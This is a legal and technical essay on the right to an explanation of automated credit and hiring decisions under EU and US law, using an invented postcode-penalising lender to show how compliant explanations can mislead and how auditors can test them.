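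The Court also only partly answered the question about checking. CK can verify the personal data used in the assessment, because a separate part of Article 15 gives her access to them. But the Court did not say that the explanation must contain enough for her to verify it, and it did not adopt the expert's list. A recipient is therefore entitled to a true explanation but may have no way to tell whether she has received one.

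### Trade secrets

A regulator or a court may be able to check an explanation when the person affected cannot. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body, not the controller, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The outcome should not be a refusal to tell the person anything.

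An Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance the result of balancing that must be done case by case.

A court in the loan case could reasonably let the lender keep its full list of postcodes confidential, and perhaps the exact weights too. Letting the lender hide that the applicant's postcode counted heavily against her would be much harder to justify, because she could not contest the decision without knowing this.

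### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, people who apply for consumer credit in the EU have had a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225). It covers ordinary consumer loans, generally up to €100,000, but not mortgages. A directive takes effect through national laws, so an applicant would normally rely on her own country's version.

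*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) treats Article 18(8) as the central provision for explaining credit scores. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision.

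This duty applies whenever automated processing is involved in the assessment, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR. The lender would also have to tell the applicant how her score affected the decision. For example, it would have to say whether she was refused automatically because her score was below 32, or whether an officer reviewed her score and her file.

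Article 18(8) requires an explanation of the assessment the lender made and of its effects, and an invented assessment would have had no effects. Like the GDPR, it uses the word "logic". Although it does not contain the words "actually applied", a court would probably follow the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and insist on a true account.

The directive also limits what a lender may take into account. Górski quotes Article 18(3), which requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". A postcode is not obviously one of those circumstances, but the lender might argue that it is evidence of them, and a court would have to decide. The applicant can challenge the use of the postcode only if the explanation mentions it.

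### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right that extends well beyond credit. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text. The article applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, when they base a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems for hiring, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes the annex's critical infrastructure category.

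A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right covers many decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It would apply to April, the job applicant in Baum and colleagues' example, whom a manager named Herbert rejected on a hiring system's recommendation. Herbert's employer would have to tell her about the recommendation and how much it affected the decision. The text does not specify whether the "main elements" include the system's grounds for its recommendation. If they don't, the employer could comply while leaving April knowing little more than Herbert did about why the system recommended rejecting her.

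In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC reads the duty broadly, so that deployers would have to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data used, how they used it and how they reached the outcome. BEUC also argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86, and CDBF thinks it could be relevant. BEUC's argument is plausible because the purposes are similar, but BEUC advocates for consumers, and its paper asks the EU for guidelines that would confirm its reading.

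#### When Article 86 applies

On the wording alone, this right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The EU postponed some provisions in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, gave the same August date before the postponement. However, the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for such systems, now apply only from 2 December 2027 (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3).

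However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before this postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

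Every system used today to refuse someone a loan or a job was in service before December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 now would therefore face two strong objections, even though the article is formally in force. It will probably help few people before December 2027 and probably won't apply to unchanged older systems for some time after that.

The invented lender might also object that its formula is not an AI system under the Act. According to the Act's recitals, the definition should not include systems based on rules that people alone have defined, so the formula may fall outside it if the lender's staff chose the three weights themselves. Neither the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive depends on this distinction.

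#### Does it cover credit scoring?

Annex III includes credit scoring, but Article 86(3) limits the new right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already applies.

BEUC lists credit among the decisions for which consumers need an explanation, and describes the EU rights as complementary safeguards. It also accepts in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains "in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

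Górski seems right about ordinary consumer loans, but the conclusion is too broad for all credit scoring. Article 86(3) removes the right only "to the extent that" another EU rule provides it. Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a business loan, and a loan officer considers the score carefully before refusing. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover the loan because the plumber is not acting as a consumer, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 could then give the plumber a right to an explanation.

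The dispute makes little difference to what the invented applicant's letter should contain. Either way, the directive requires the lender to explain the credit assessment, and a letter that satisfied the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would very probably satisfy Article 86 too.

### US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether or not a decision was automated. A creditor that refuses an application, closes an account or makes its terms worse must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and under the official commentary they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

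The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. A creditor may use them, but if the real reason is not on the list, it must change the form or write the reason in rather than tick the nearest one. In Regulation B's example, a creditor that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are policy statements to the bodies that enforce consumer finance law. The earlier one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with complex algorithms. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported the CFPB's view that a creditor cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for a model's refusals therefore could not lawfully use that model for credit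 decisions.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023), the CFPB addressed the sample forms. It was concerned about models that use data applicants would not expect, such as where they shop. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely not be good enough, even if the creditor treats the profession as a sign of future income. If a creditor cuts a customer's credit limit because of her purchases, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the creditor would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods. The CFPB warned separately that using some of these factors may amount to unlawful discrimination.

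In May 2025 the CFPB revoked nearly 70 guidance documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The 2022 circular was among them. The revocation has limited effect on the duty to give reasons, because the circulars did not create that duty. The CFPB described them as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside it. The Act and Regulation B require specific principal reasons, and the official commentary contains the words about factors "actually considered or scored". Regulation B's appendix on the forms contains the rule against ticking the nearest reason.

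The withdrawal removes the CFPB's explicit statement that the rules apply to opaque models, which clearly warned creditors how it would enforce them. A creditor could now argue more easily that its approximate reasons are good enough, but it would still have to reconcile that argument with the word "actually". Regulation B has also changed since then. NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries* lists a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, so anyone checking a notice should use the current text.

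If the invented lender operated in the United States, it would have to add the postcode to its letter. "Area of residence" might be too vague, but "your postcode" would probably be enough, just as "length of residence" is. The applicant would learn the true factor, but not the list, the 12 points or the score she would have had elsewhere. The CFPB recognised this limit in a footnote and concluded that naming the specific factor matters even more when its connection with credit is not obvious.

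The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a separate duty that also applies to employers, landlords and insurers. Anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, and who used a credit score, must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. These are reasons for the score and not necessarily for the decision. For example, a lender could refuse someone with a good score because of a short employment history. A list of key factors therefore does not satisfy the ECOA duty.

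### Reasons invented after the fact

US courts dealt with substitute reasons long before automated scoring. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The SEC had based the order on earlier court decisions, which the Supreme Court found did not support it. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience. The Court refused to consider this argument because it would judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency had given for it. The SEC later reached the same decision again, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

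The *Chenery* rule holds an agency to its stated reason, but that reason may not be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had gone looking for a department to make the request. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back. Courts seldom inquire into officials' motives this way. Here, the judges had internal emails and testimony to compare with the official account.

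Both cases concern federal agencies, not private lenders. If a federal agency used a scoring system to refuse someone a benefit and gave her income as the reason, it could not defend the refusal in court by pointing to her postcode instead. But if the agency gave a plausible reason that had played no part in the refusal, she would need evidence from inside the agency to prove that.

The table compares what each rule demands.

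| Rule | Who must explain | True account of the actual factors | Intelligible to the person | Overall demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controllers that make solely automated decisions | Yes, the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Yes, concise and in plain language | Both |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lenders whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Implied, since the explanation must be of the assessment itself | Yes, clear and comprehensible | Both, with truth implied |
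| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems, where no other EU right applies | Implied, through the "main elements of the decision" | Yes, clear and meaningful | Both, with truth implied |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Creditors | Yes, the specific principal reasons | Limited, since the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted | Mainly truth |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Anyone who uses a credit score from a consumer report in an adverse action | Yes, but only for the score | Limited to a list of key factors | Mainly truth |
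| *Chenery* rule | US federal agencies whose decisions go to court | Partly, since the agency must defend the grounds it gave | Clear enough for a court to review | Mainly truth |

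## How an explanation can comply and leave the person uninformed

A letter that contains everything a rule lists can leave the applicant uninformed in several ways, often without a false word in it.

### General weights in place of the reasons in this case

A lender can tell a refused applicant how much each factor counts on average across all applicants without telling her how much it counted in her case. Suppose one applicant in ten lives in a listed postcode, and income and use of credit each typically move a score 6 points up or down from the average. Postcode moves it down 10.8 points for applicants on the list and up 1.2 points for everyone else, so the average size of its effect is about 2 points. The lender could then accurately tell every applicant that income and use of credit each carry about 42% of the weight and postcode about 15%. The refused applicant would conclude that her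 postcode mattered least, although it accounts for 12 of the 16 points between her score and that of the average approved applicant.

Courts have accepted explanations that can leave the person uninformed. Drawing on Metikoš and Ausloos's survey of European cases, *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025), Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required companies to disclose only aggregate weights. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Górski warns that such figures can mislead. For example, a model may give income half the weight in general, even though credit history decided the particular case.

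The Amsterdam court asked for more than that summary suggests. On 4 April 2023 it ruled on three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), one ruling referred to the factors and their weight at an aggregate level, while another required the information to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The loan case shows that aggregate weights can easily fail this second requirement, so a company that disclosed only those weights would be relying on only part of what the court said.

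The Vienna position is probably out of date. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a later ruling that held a credit agency to the standard of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

General weights are easy to recognise, because the lender could send the same paragraph to somebody it approved.

### The nearest item on a checklist

A scoring model may use hundreds of variables, while a standard form lists only a few reasons, so someone at the lender has to write a table matching each variable to a reason on the form. If the form has no line for postcode, that person might choose "length of residence", since both concern where the applicant lives. A reviewer who compared the rejection letter with the form would find nothing wrong. The applicant would conclude that she should stay at her address for longer, although the lender refused her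 the loan because of her postcode.

US law forbids this substitution, so the letter only appears to comply. The error may still last for years, because a reader can't tell from a single letter which variable produced the phrase, and the table repeats the mistake every time.

A stated reason that matches nothing in the model is a warning sign. The invented lender, for example, has no figure for length of residence and may never have asked for one. An inspector could find the mismatch in an afternoon by comparing the table of printed reasons with the list of the model's inputs. It would also be suspicious if a lender with an unusual model never used the "other" line on the form.

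### Correct numbers that the reader cannot use

Now suppose the letter reads: "Base value 42; income −2; credit utilisation −2; postcode −12; output 26." Every figure is right, and the postcode is included. An applicant who understood feature attribution could learn a lot from this. Most people would not know what the 42 stands for, and they could not tell that 6 more points would have been enough, because the letter omits the pass mark.

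Much of Górski's evidence concerns explanations of this kind. In earlier studies, some of them his own, researchers showed people the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most), and the readers were unsure what to make of it. Lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, received passages of text with some fragments marked as relevant. Tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. None of these studies tested borrowers or letters written for customers. Borrowers would probably struggle with raw output at least as much as lawyers did, but that is an inference.

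Leaving out the numbers is also a problem. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, criticises the Court of Justice for treating a system's mathematical formula as too technical to give to the person. If the formula is withheld, the company writes and selects the whole explanation, and it has an interest in not being held accountable. An applicant who cannot read a formula may know a debt adviser or a consumer organisation that can. The best arrangement is probably a plain letter with the figures attached.

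Numbers of this sort usually come with nothing to compare them to. If a letter gives a score without the pass mark, or a share without saying what it is a share of, few readers can use the number.

### The least awkward of several true explanations

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved with 20% of her credit in use, or with an income of €3,600. Both explanations leave out the postcode and suggest that the lender found her finances too weak.

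If she follows the advice and pays down her debt, she will get the loan when she applies again and have no reason to suspect anything. But if her credit limits add up to €10,000, she has to find €1,500 that a neighbour with the same finances who lives just outside the listed area would not need.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give this practice a precise definition. They start with all the counterfactuals that the provider's models and explanation methods would produce for one person. A measure of quality, such as the fewest changes, ranks them from best to worst, with a fixed rule for ties. If the provider gives the person any counterfactual other than the one ranked first, it is cherry-picked:

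rank(explanation given) > 1

In one example, a lender called Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have given her the one about gender.

The invented lender would be harder to catch. Each of its three counterfactuals changes one factor, so a count of changes produces a three-way tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides. The lender could instead measure distance, after rescaling each factor so that its full range equals 1. If applicants' incomes run from €1,000 to €6,000, the three changes have these sizes:

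| Change | Score afterwards | Factors changed | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use from 35% to 20% | 32 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Income from €2,400 to €3,600 | 32 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Listed postcode to unlisted postcode | 38 | 1 | 1.00 |

Credit use comes first and the postcode last, because a yes-or-no factor can only change by its full range. By the definition, a lender that had chosen this measure in advance would not have cherry-picked, but the applicant would still know nothing about the postcode.

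Hinns and colleagues illustrate the same bias with a woman who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract. Her best counterfactual by number of changes is a higher income and a different gender. Her best by rescaled distance is a slightly higher income, a permanent contract and one more year of age, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044 for the first. A provider could look at all the candidates, pick the one it liked, and then announce whichever measure ranked that one first, a practice Hinns and colleagues call "omittance".

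Their definition assumes that the measure is sound and that the provider fixed it beforehand, and they leave each field to decide what counts as sound. In lending, whether a letter that meets the definition informs the applicant depends mostly on that assumption. A sound rule would probably have to require the letter to mention any factor that could have reversed the decision by itself, however large a distance the formula assigns to it.

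Besides being selective, providers can construct explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. Researchers call this fairwashing, and no known detection method eliminates it completely.

An applicant may suspect that a lender's letter leaves out some reasons if it recommends changes only to things she already expected the lender to consider, but this isn't proof, because an honest letter may look the same. A different result for a neighbour with the same finances is much better evidence.

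### How far an auditor can detect the selection

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. They generated counterfactuals with a program called DiCE. Its random version replaces one of a person's details with a value from somebody else's record, then tries two details, then three, until the decision changes. Each random seed starts a different search, so ten seeds gave ten candidate explanations for each person. The imaginary provider secretly avoided candidates that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

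An auditor with the code, the random seeds and the stated measure could sometimes catch a provider misstating how it chose counterfactuals. If the provider claimed to choose the nearest one, the auditor could see that some were not the nearest. A claim to choose the one with the fewest changes was harder to disprove because many counterfactuals tied. The first ten cases showed nothing wrong, but eight of the first hundred showed that the claim was false.

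Without the seeds, the auditor has to look for indirect signs, such as explanations that are worse on average than expected. Hinns and colleagues made 200 runs with different seeds, half of which were restricted from changing the sensitive details, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people in each run. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first success, so the restriction can keep it from making pointless changes. Choosing another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seeds. An auditor therefore could not tell deliberate avoidance of the sensitive details from ordinary variation.

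People who have only their letters have practically no way to detect a misleading explanation, unless the provider says that its model is simple. The letters may then describe behaviour that no simple model could produce. For example, no linear model can approve only high earners of one sex and only low earners of the other. Similarly, if the loan applicant and her neighbour have the same income and use of credit but get different results, no fixed formula based on those two factors alone could have decided both cases.

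These findings are discouraging, but they concern the difficult question of whether the provider chose dishonestly. An auditor who is allowed to run the model can more easily check whether the letter omitted a decisive factor, on purpose or not. She can change only the applicant's postcode and run the model once, and the score of 38 shows that the letter did omit one. This test is less reliable for a complex model, where a sensitive factor may matter only in combination with others or may act through a substitute.

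Hinns and colleagues recommend prevention over detection. Providers would disclose their models, methods, measures and seeds, and regulators would agree on standards for each industry, including which seeds to use. They warn that an auditor who reproduces an explanation has shown only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

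### Is the right to an explanation a fiction?

Górski calls the present situation a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with transparency rules that has no real effect. He argues that developers created explanation methods for their own needs, such as finding faults in a model. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, and a lender does not give them that by passing on a method's raw output or mentioning that it used AI. He also cites research that found banks use explanations mainly to improve their models, which matches his own experience.

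Górski thinks lenders should justify their decisions instead. A Polish court may rely on an expert, but it cannot give the expert's opinion as its whole justification. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects them.

His evidence shows that raw technical output confuses people, which is a narrower conclusion than "fiction". It does not show that a letter would fail if it named the postcode, gave the 12 points and stated the pass mark. His remedy has the same weakness as Babic and colleagues' proposal, because the justification need not match the real grounds. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, guided by logical rules. Unless those rules tied every sentence to the factors used in the decision, lenders'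 letters would be more persuasive but no more accurate.

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) calls rights to an explanation "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because the law expects an intelligible cause and a justification, and most machine-learning systems can supply neither. The paper argues that counterfactuals do not close the gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision. It proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", which ties transparency to justification. It accepts that explanations can help auditors, but not that they are enough to make algorithms legally accountable.

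That gap exists even when the model is completely readable, like the invented formula. Only rules about what lenders may consider can close it, but the applicant needs an explanation before she can invoke those rules.

Metikoš worries that explanations may make people less likely to object. Research on procedural justice has found that people can value being informed and heard even when it doesn't affect the outcome, so a considerate letter could calm somebody who has good grounds for complaint. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires a true account, although Metikoš writes that the GDPR gives no right to an *accurate* explanation. He is right that the people affected cannot check whether they have received one.

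Other kinds of disclosure have had similar problems for decades. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine laws that make AI developers describe their training data, and name three fallacies:

- *The specification gap.* The required information does not serve the stated purpose. California's law makes developers say whether their datasets include personal information, but somebody who wants to know whether her own data is there would need to query the dataset.
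- *The enforcement gap.* Nobody makes sure that the disclosures are made and correct. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.
- *The impact gap.* Correct information changes nothing, or changes the wrong thing. After sesame labelling became compulsory in the United States, more products listed sesame, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting it.

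The sesame example has a close parallel in lending. A lender that lists every factor it might ever consider can't be accused of leaving one out, but its applicants can't tell which one mattered. The impact gap may be smaller for individual explanations, though, because someone who has just been denied a loan has a stronger motive to read the letter than most shoppers have to study a label.

### Ranking methods by their fit with the AI Act

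A lender that wants to comply may look for an explanation method that suits the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rank ten methods. They scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether it names only factors that influenced the result, whether it omits only irrelevant ones, whether it explains similar cases similarly, and how short its explanations are. They also decided which properties each part of the Act requires, counting mandatory properties in full and partly required ones at half. The final score, between 0 and 1, averages the results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

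For Article 86, which gives affected people the right to an explanation, SHAP scored highest at 0.80. Anchors scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to help extract if-then rules, scored 0.67.

This exercise turns the Act's vague words into properties that an engineer can discuss with a lawyer. It also guards against some of the failures described above. Sovrano and colleagues' Article 86 ranking excludes methods that describe only the model in general, which rules out sending everyone the same weights. They also mark a method down if it misses relevant factors.

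However, the ranking compares explanation methods and doesn't assess the letter the applicant receives. The invented lender could run SHAP correctly and still print only two of its three results in the letter. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately leave out presentation because, they argue, the law seldom prescribes it. As a result, their top-ranked method is one of those whose output confused readers in the studies Górski cites.

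The ranking also depends on judgement. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed all of them. They say the scores do not prove compliance. The ranking held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they always gave faithfulness, robustness and complexity equal weight. For Article 86, complexity means only how short the explanation is. If it counted double, as it perhaps should for a lay reader, Anchors would overtake SHAP by 0.76 to 0.75.

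Even the top mark for faithfulness applies only to exact SHAP values, and lenders may use faster approximations. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) note in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that explanations from LIME and SHAP do not necessarily match the model. They looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, company directors' duties and product liability, and concluded that each area of law requires explanations with different properties. No current method fully meets these requirements, especially on correctness and on stating how confident the reader can be in an explanation. A single ranking is therefore reasonable for shortlisting methods, but a poor basis for telling a court that a letter was adequate.

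### What formal duties still achieve

A duty to explain can be worth having even if the applicant learns nothing from her letter. The letter is a dated record of the reasons the lender gave, and without the duty that record might not exist. If a regulator later obtains the formula, it can compare the two and see that the letter left out the postcode.

The duty also lets people go to court. Uber's drivers did not have a good explanation when they sued, but they had a right to ask for one, and the Amsterdam court granted most of the requests. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court also found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would harm their trade secrets, but the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, as Metikoš reports.

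Regulators can also act on poor explanations. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a case involving the credit agency KSV1870 and a company that automatically accepted or rejected customers. The data protection authority allowed the company's automated decisions but reprimanded the company for giving too little information about the decisions and their logic. It also barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without their consent.

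The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Shen and colleagues think that a duty to disclose how training data was collected might discourage developers from taking data from services that forbid it. But they also observe that full disclosure can expose a developer to lawsuits, which gives it a reason to disclose as little as possible. A lender that uses a questionable factor has the same reason. Deterrence is most likely where the rule requires disclosure of the specific factor and somebody occasionally checks. If the invented lender had to name the postcode in every letter where it had changed the decision, its managers might drop the list to avoid complaints.

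## Testing whether the stated factors drove the decision

According to the lender's letter, the applicant's income and use of credit led to the refusal. Someone with access to the model can check this claim. If the model takes structured data, meaning values in fixed fields such as income or postcode, an intervention test needs only a few runs, in which the tester changes some fields and keeps the rest the same.

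### The procedure

Before changing anything, the tester should run the original application again and confirm that the system still gives a score of 26 and a refusal. If it doesn't, the lender has changed something since the original decision, and the tester would be testing a different system. Each run should continue to the final decision, because a business rule such as a blacklist could refuse the applicant whatever her score.

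Step 1 is to list the stated factors and find the fields each one refers to. In a larger model, a phrase such as "insufficient income" may refer to several fields, and the tester has to include them all. The remaining fields, here only the postcode, are the unstated factors.

In step 2 the tester sets the stated factors to a neutral value and runs the application again. In step 3 she restores them and does the same with the unstated factors. If the neutral value is that of the average approved applicant, the results are:

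| Run | Income | Credit in use | Postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | €2,400 | 35% | Listed | 26 | Refused |
| Step 2: stated factors neutral | €2,800 | 30% | Listed | 30 | Refused |
| Step 3: unstated factor neutral | €2,400 | 35% | Unlisted | 38 | Approved |

The letter fails both steps. If it had named the right factors, the result would have been approval in step 2 and refusal in step 3. If both steps lead to approval, the refusal needed both groups of factors, so the letter has left out something decisive. If both lead to refusal, each group was enough for a refusal by itself. This is the case for the applicant using 60% of her credit, who scores 30 in step 2 and 28 in step 3. A letter to her that mentioned only her finances would give a real reason, but she could fix everything in it and still not get the loan.

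### Measuring the result

Two common measures quantify these steps. Let *f* be the score, *x* the applicant's actual data, and *S* the set of stated factors.

Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x* with *S* neutral) − *f*(*x*) = 30 − 26 = 4

Sufficiency = *f*(*x* with everything except *S* neutral) − *f*(*x*) = 38 − 26 = 12

This order of subtraction is for a refusal, where removing a real reason should raise the score. For an approval, the order is reversed. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the stated factors strongly affected the score. Despite the confusing name, *low* sufficiency is also good, because it means the stated factors alone nearly reproduce the original score.

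| Factors the letter names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Income and credit use | 4 | 12 |
| Postcode | 12 | 4 |
| Income and postcode | 14 | 2 |
| All three | 16 | 0 |

A letter that names every factor gets a perfect score, so the measures are only useful if the number of factors in an explanation is limited. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, uses the top 20% of features. With a linear formula, the two measures always add up to the same total, here 16, so one of them is redundant. The total can change when factors interact. If the lender took off the 12 points only from people in listed postcodes who earned less than €2,500, replacing either the income or the postcode with a neutral value would remove the whole penalty, and both measures would count it.

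Neither measure accounts for the pass mark. Four points would have changed the decision for an applicant on 29, but this applicant needed six. A tester should therefore report the decision as well as the points.

A *deletion curve* tests the order in which an explanation ranks the factors. The tester makes them neutral one at a time, starting with the factor that supposedly mattered most, and plots the score after each step. If the lender ranks credit use first, income second and postcode last, the scores run 26, 28, 30, 42, and the applicant passes only at the last step. If it ranks the postcode first, then income and credit use, they run 26, 38, 40, 42, and she passes at once. The area under the curve summarises the difference:

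Area = average over all steps of (score before the step + score after it) ÷ 2

This gives an area of 30.7 for the lender's order and 37.3 for the other one. In a refusal, the better ranking has the larger area. Published curves often track the model's confidence in its original answer, or its accuracy. A good ranking makes those curves fall quickly, so the smaller area is better.

### Choosing the neutral value

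The result depends on which values are treated as neutral, and a lender could exploit this. Suppose it used the averages for its best customers, who earned €4,000 and used 15% of their credit. The score in step 2 would be 42, and the letter would appear to have named decisive factors. If the lender instead used the average refused applicant, and most refused applicants lived in listed postcodes, the "neutral" postcode might itself be listed, and step 3 would not change the score.

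Attribution methods have the same choice built in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these methods as specifications of hidden mathematical choices, including the baseline and what counts as a feature being "present". It cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tried two baselines for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case. Using each feature's average as the baseline generally worked worse than using its minimum. They conclude that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

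For a refusal, the average approved applicant is a sensible source of neutral values, because the refused applicant wants to know why others got a loan and she did not. The tester should choose these values before seeing any results and use the same source for every factor. Repeating the test with a second set of neutral values shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

Averages work poorly for yes-or-no factors. If a quarter of the reference group lived in listed postcodes, the average would be 0.25, but each person's value is either 0 or 1. The tester can instead draw values from real records and average the results, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths* does in one of its comparison methods. Three draws in four would give the applicant 38 points, and one would give her 26. The average is 35, but it is more useful to tell her that she would be approved in three draws out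 of four.

### Unrealistic inputs

Changing one field can produce an applicant who could not exist. Suppose a lender also uses age and years in the current job. If the test replaces a 20-year-old's years in the job with the average, 11, the model scores someone who started work at nine. Its training data included no such cases, so the score is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

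In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue on principle that an explanation's grade should not depend on how the model behaves "off-manifold", meaning on combinations of values unlike the real data. Many attribution methods, and many tests of them, rely on such combinations.

That principle is a good reason to keep the alterations plausible, but it is too strict if it rules out every altered application, because the applicant's question is about an altered application. The postcode swap in the loan case is plausible, since the altered application describes her neighbour across the boundary. For other factors, the tester can copy values from a real applicant who is otherwise similar, and discard altered applications that resemble nobody in the records.

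### Correlated factors and retraining

Suppose the letter lists income as a reason, and the model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Raising only the income field makes the record inconsistent and misses the influence that income has through the ratio, so the tester should change both together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this with a theoretical argument that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to individual features fail, even for very simple functions, while attribution to groups can still work.

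Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. If two features carry much the same information, equally good models can differ in which one matters more. A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the next, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about some of the models or leave the two features tied. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

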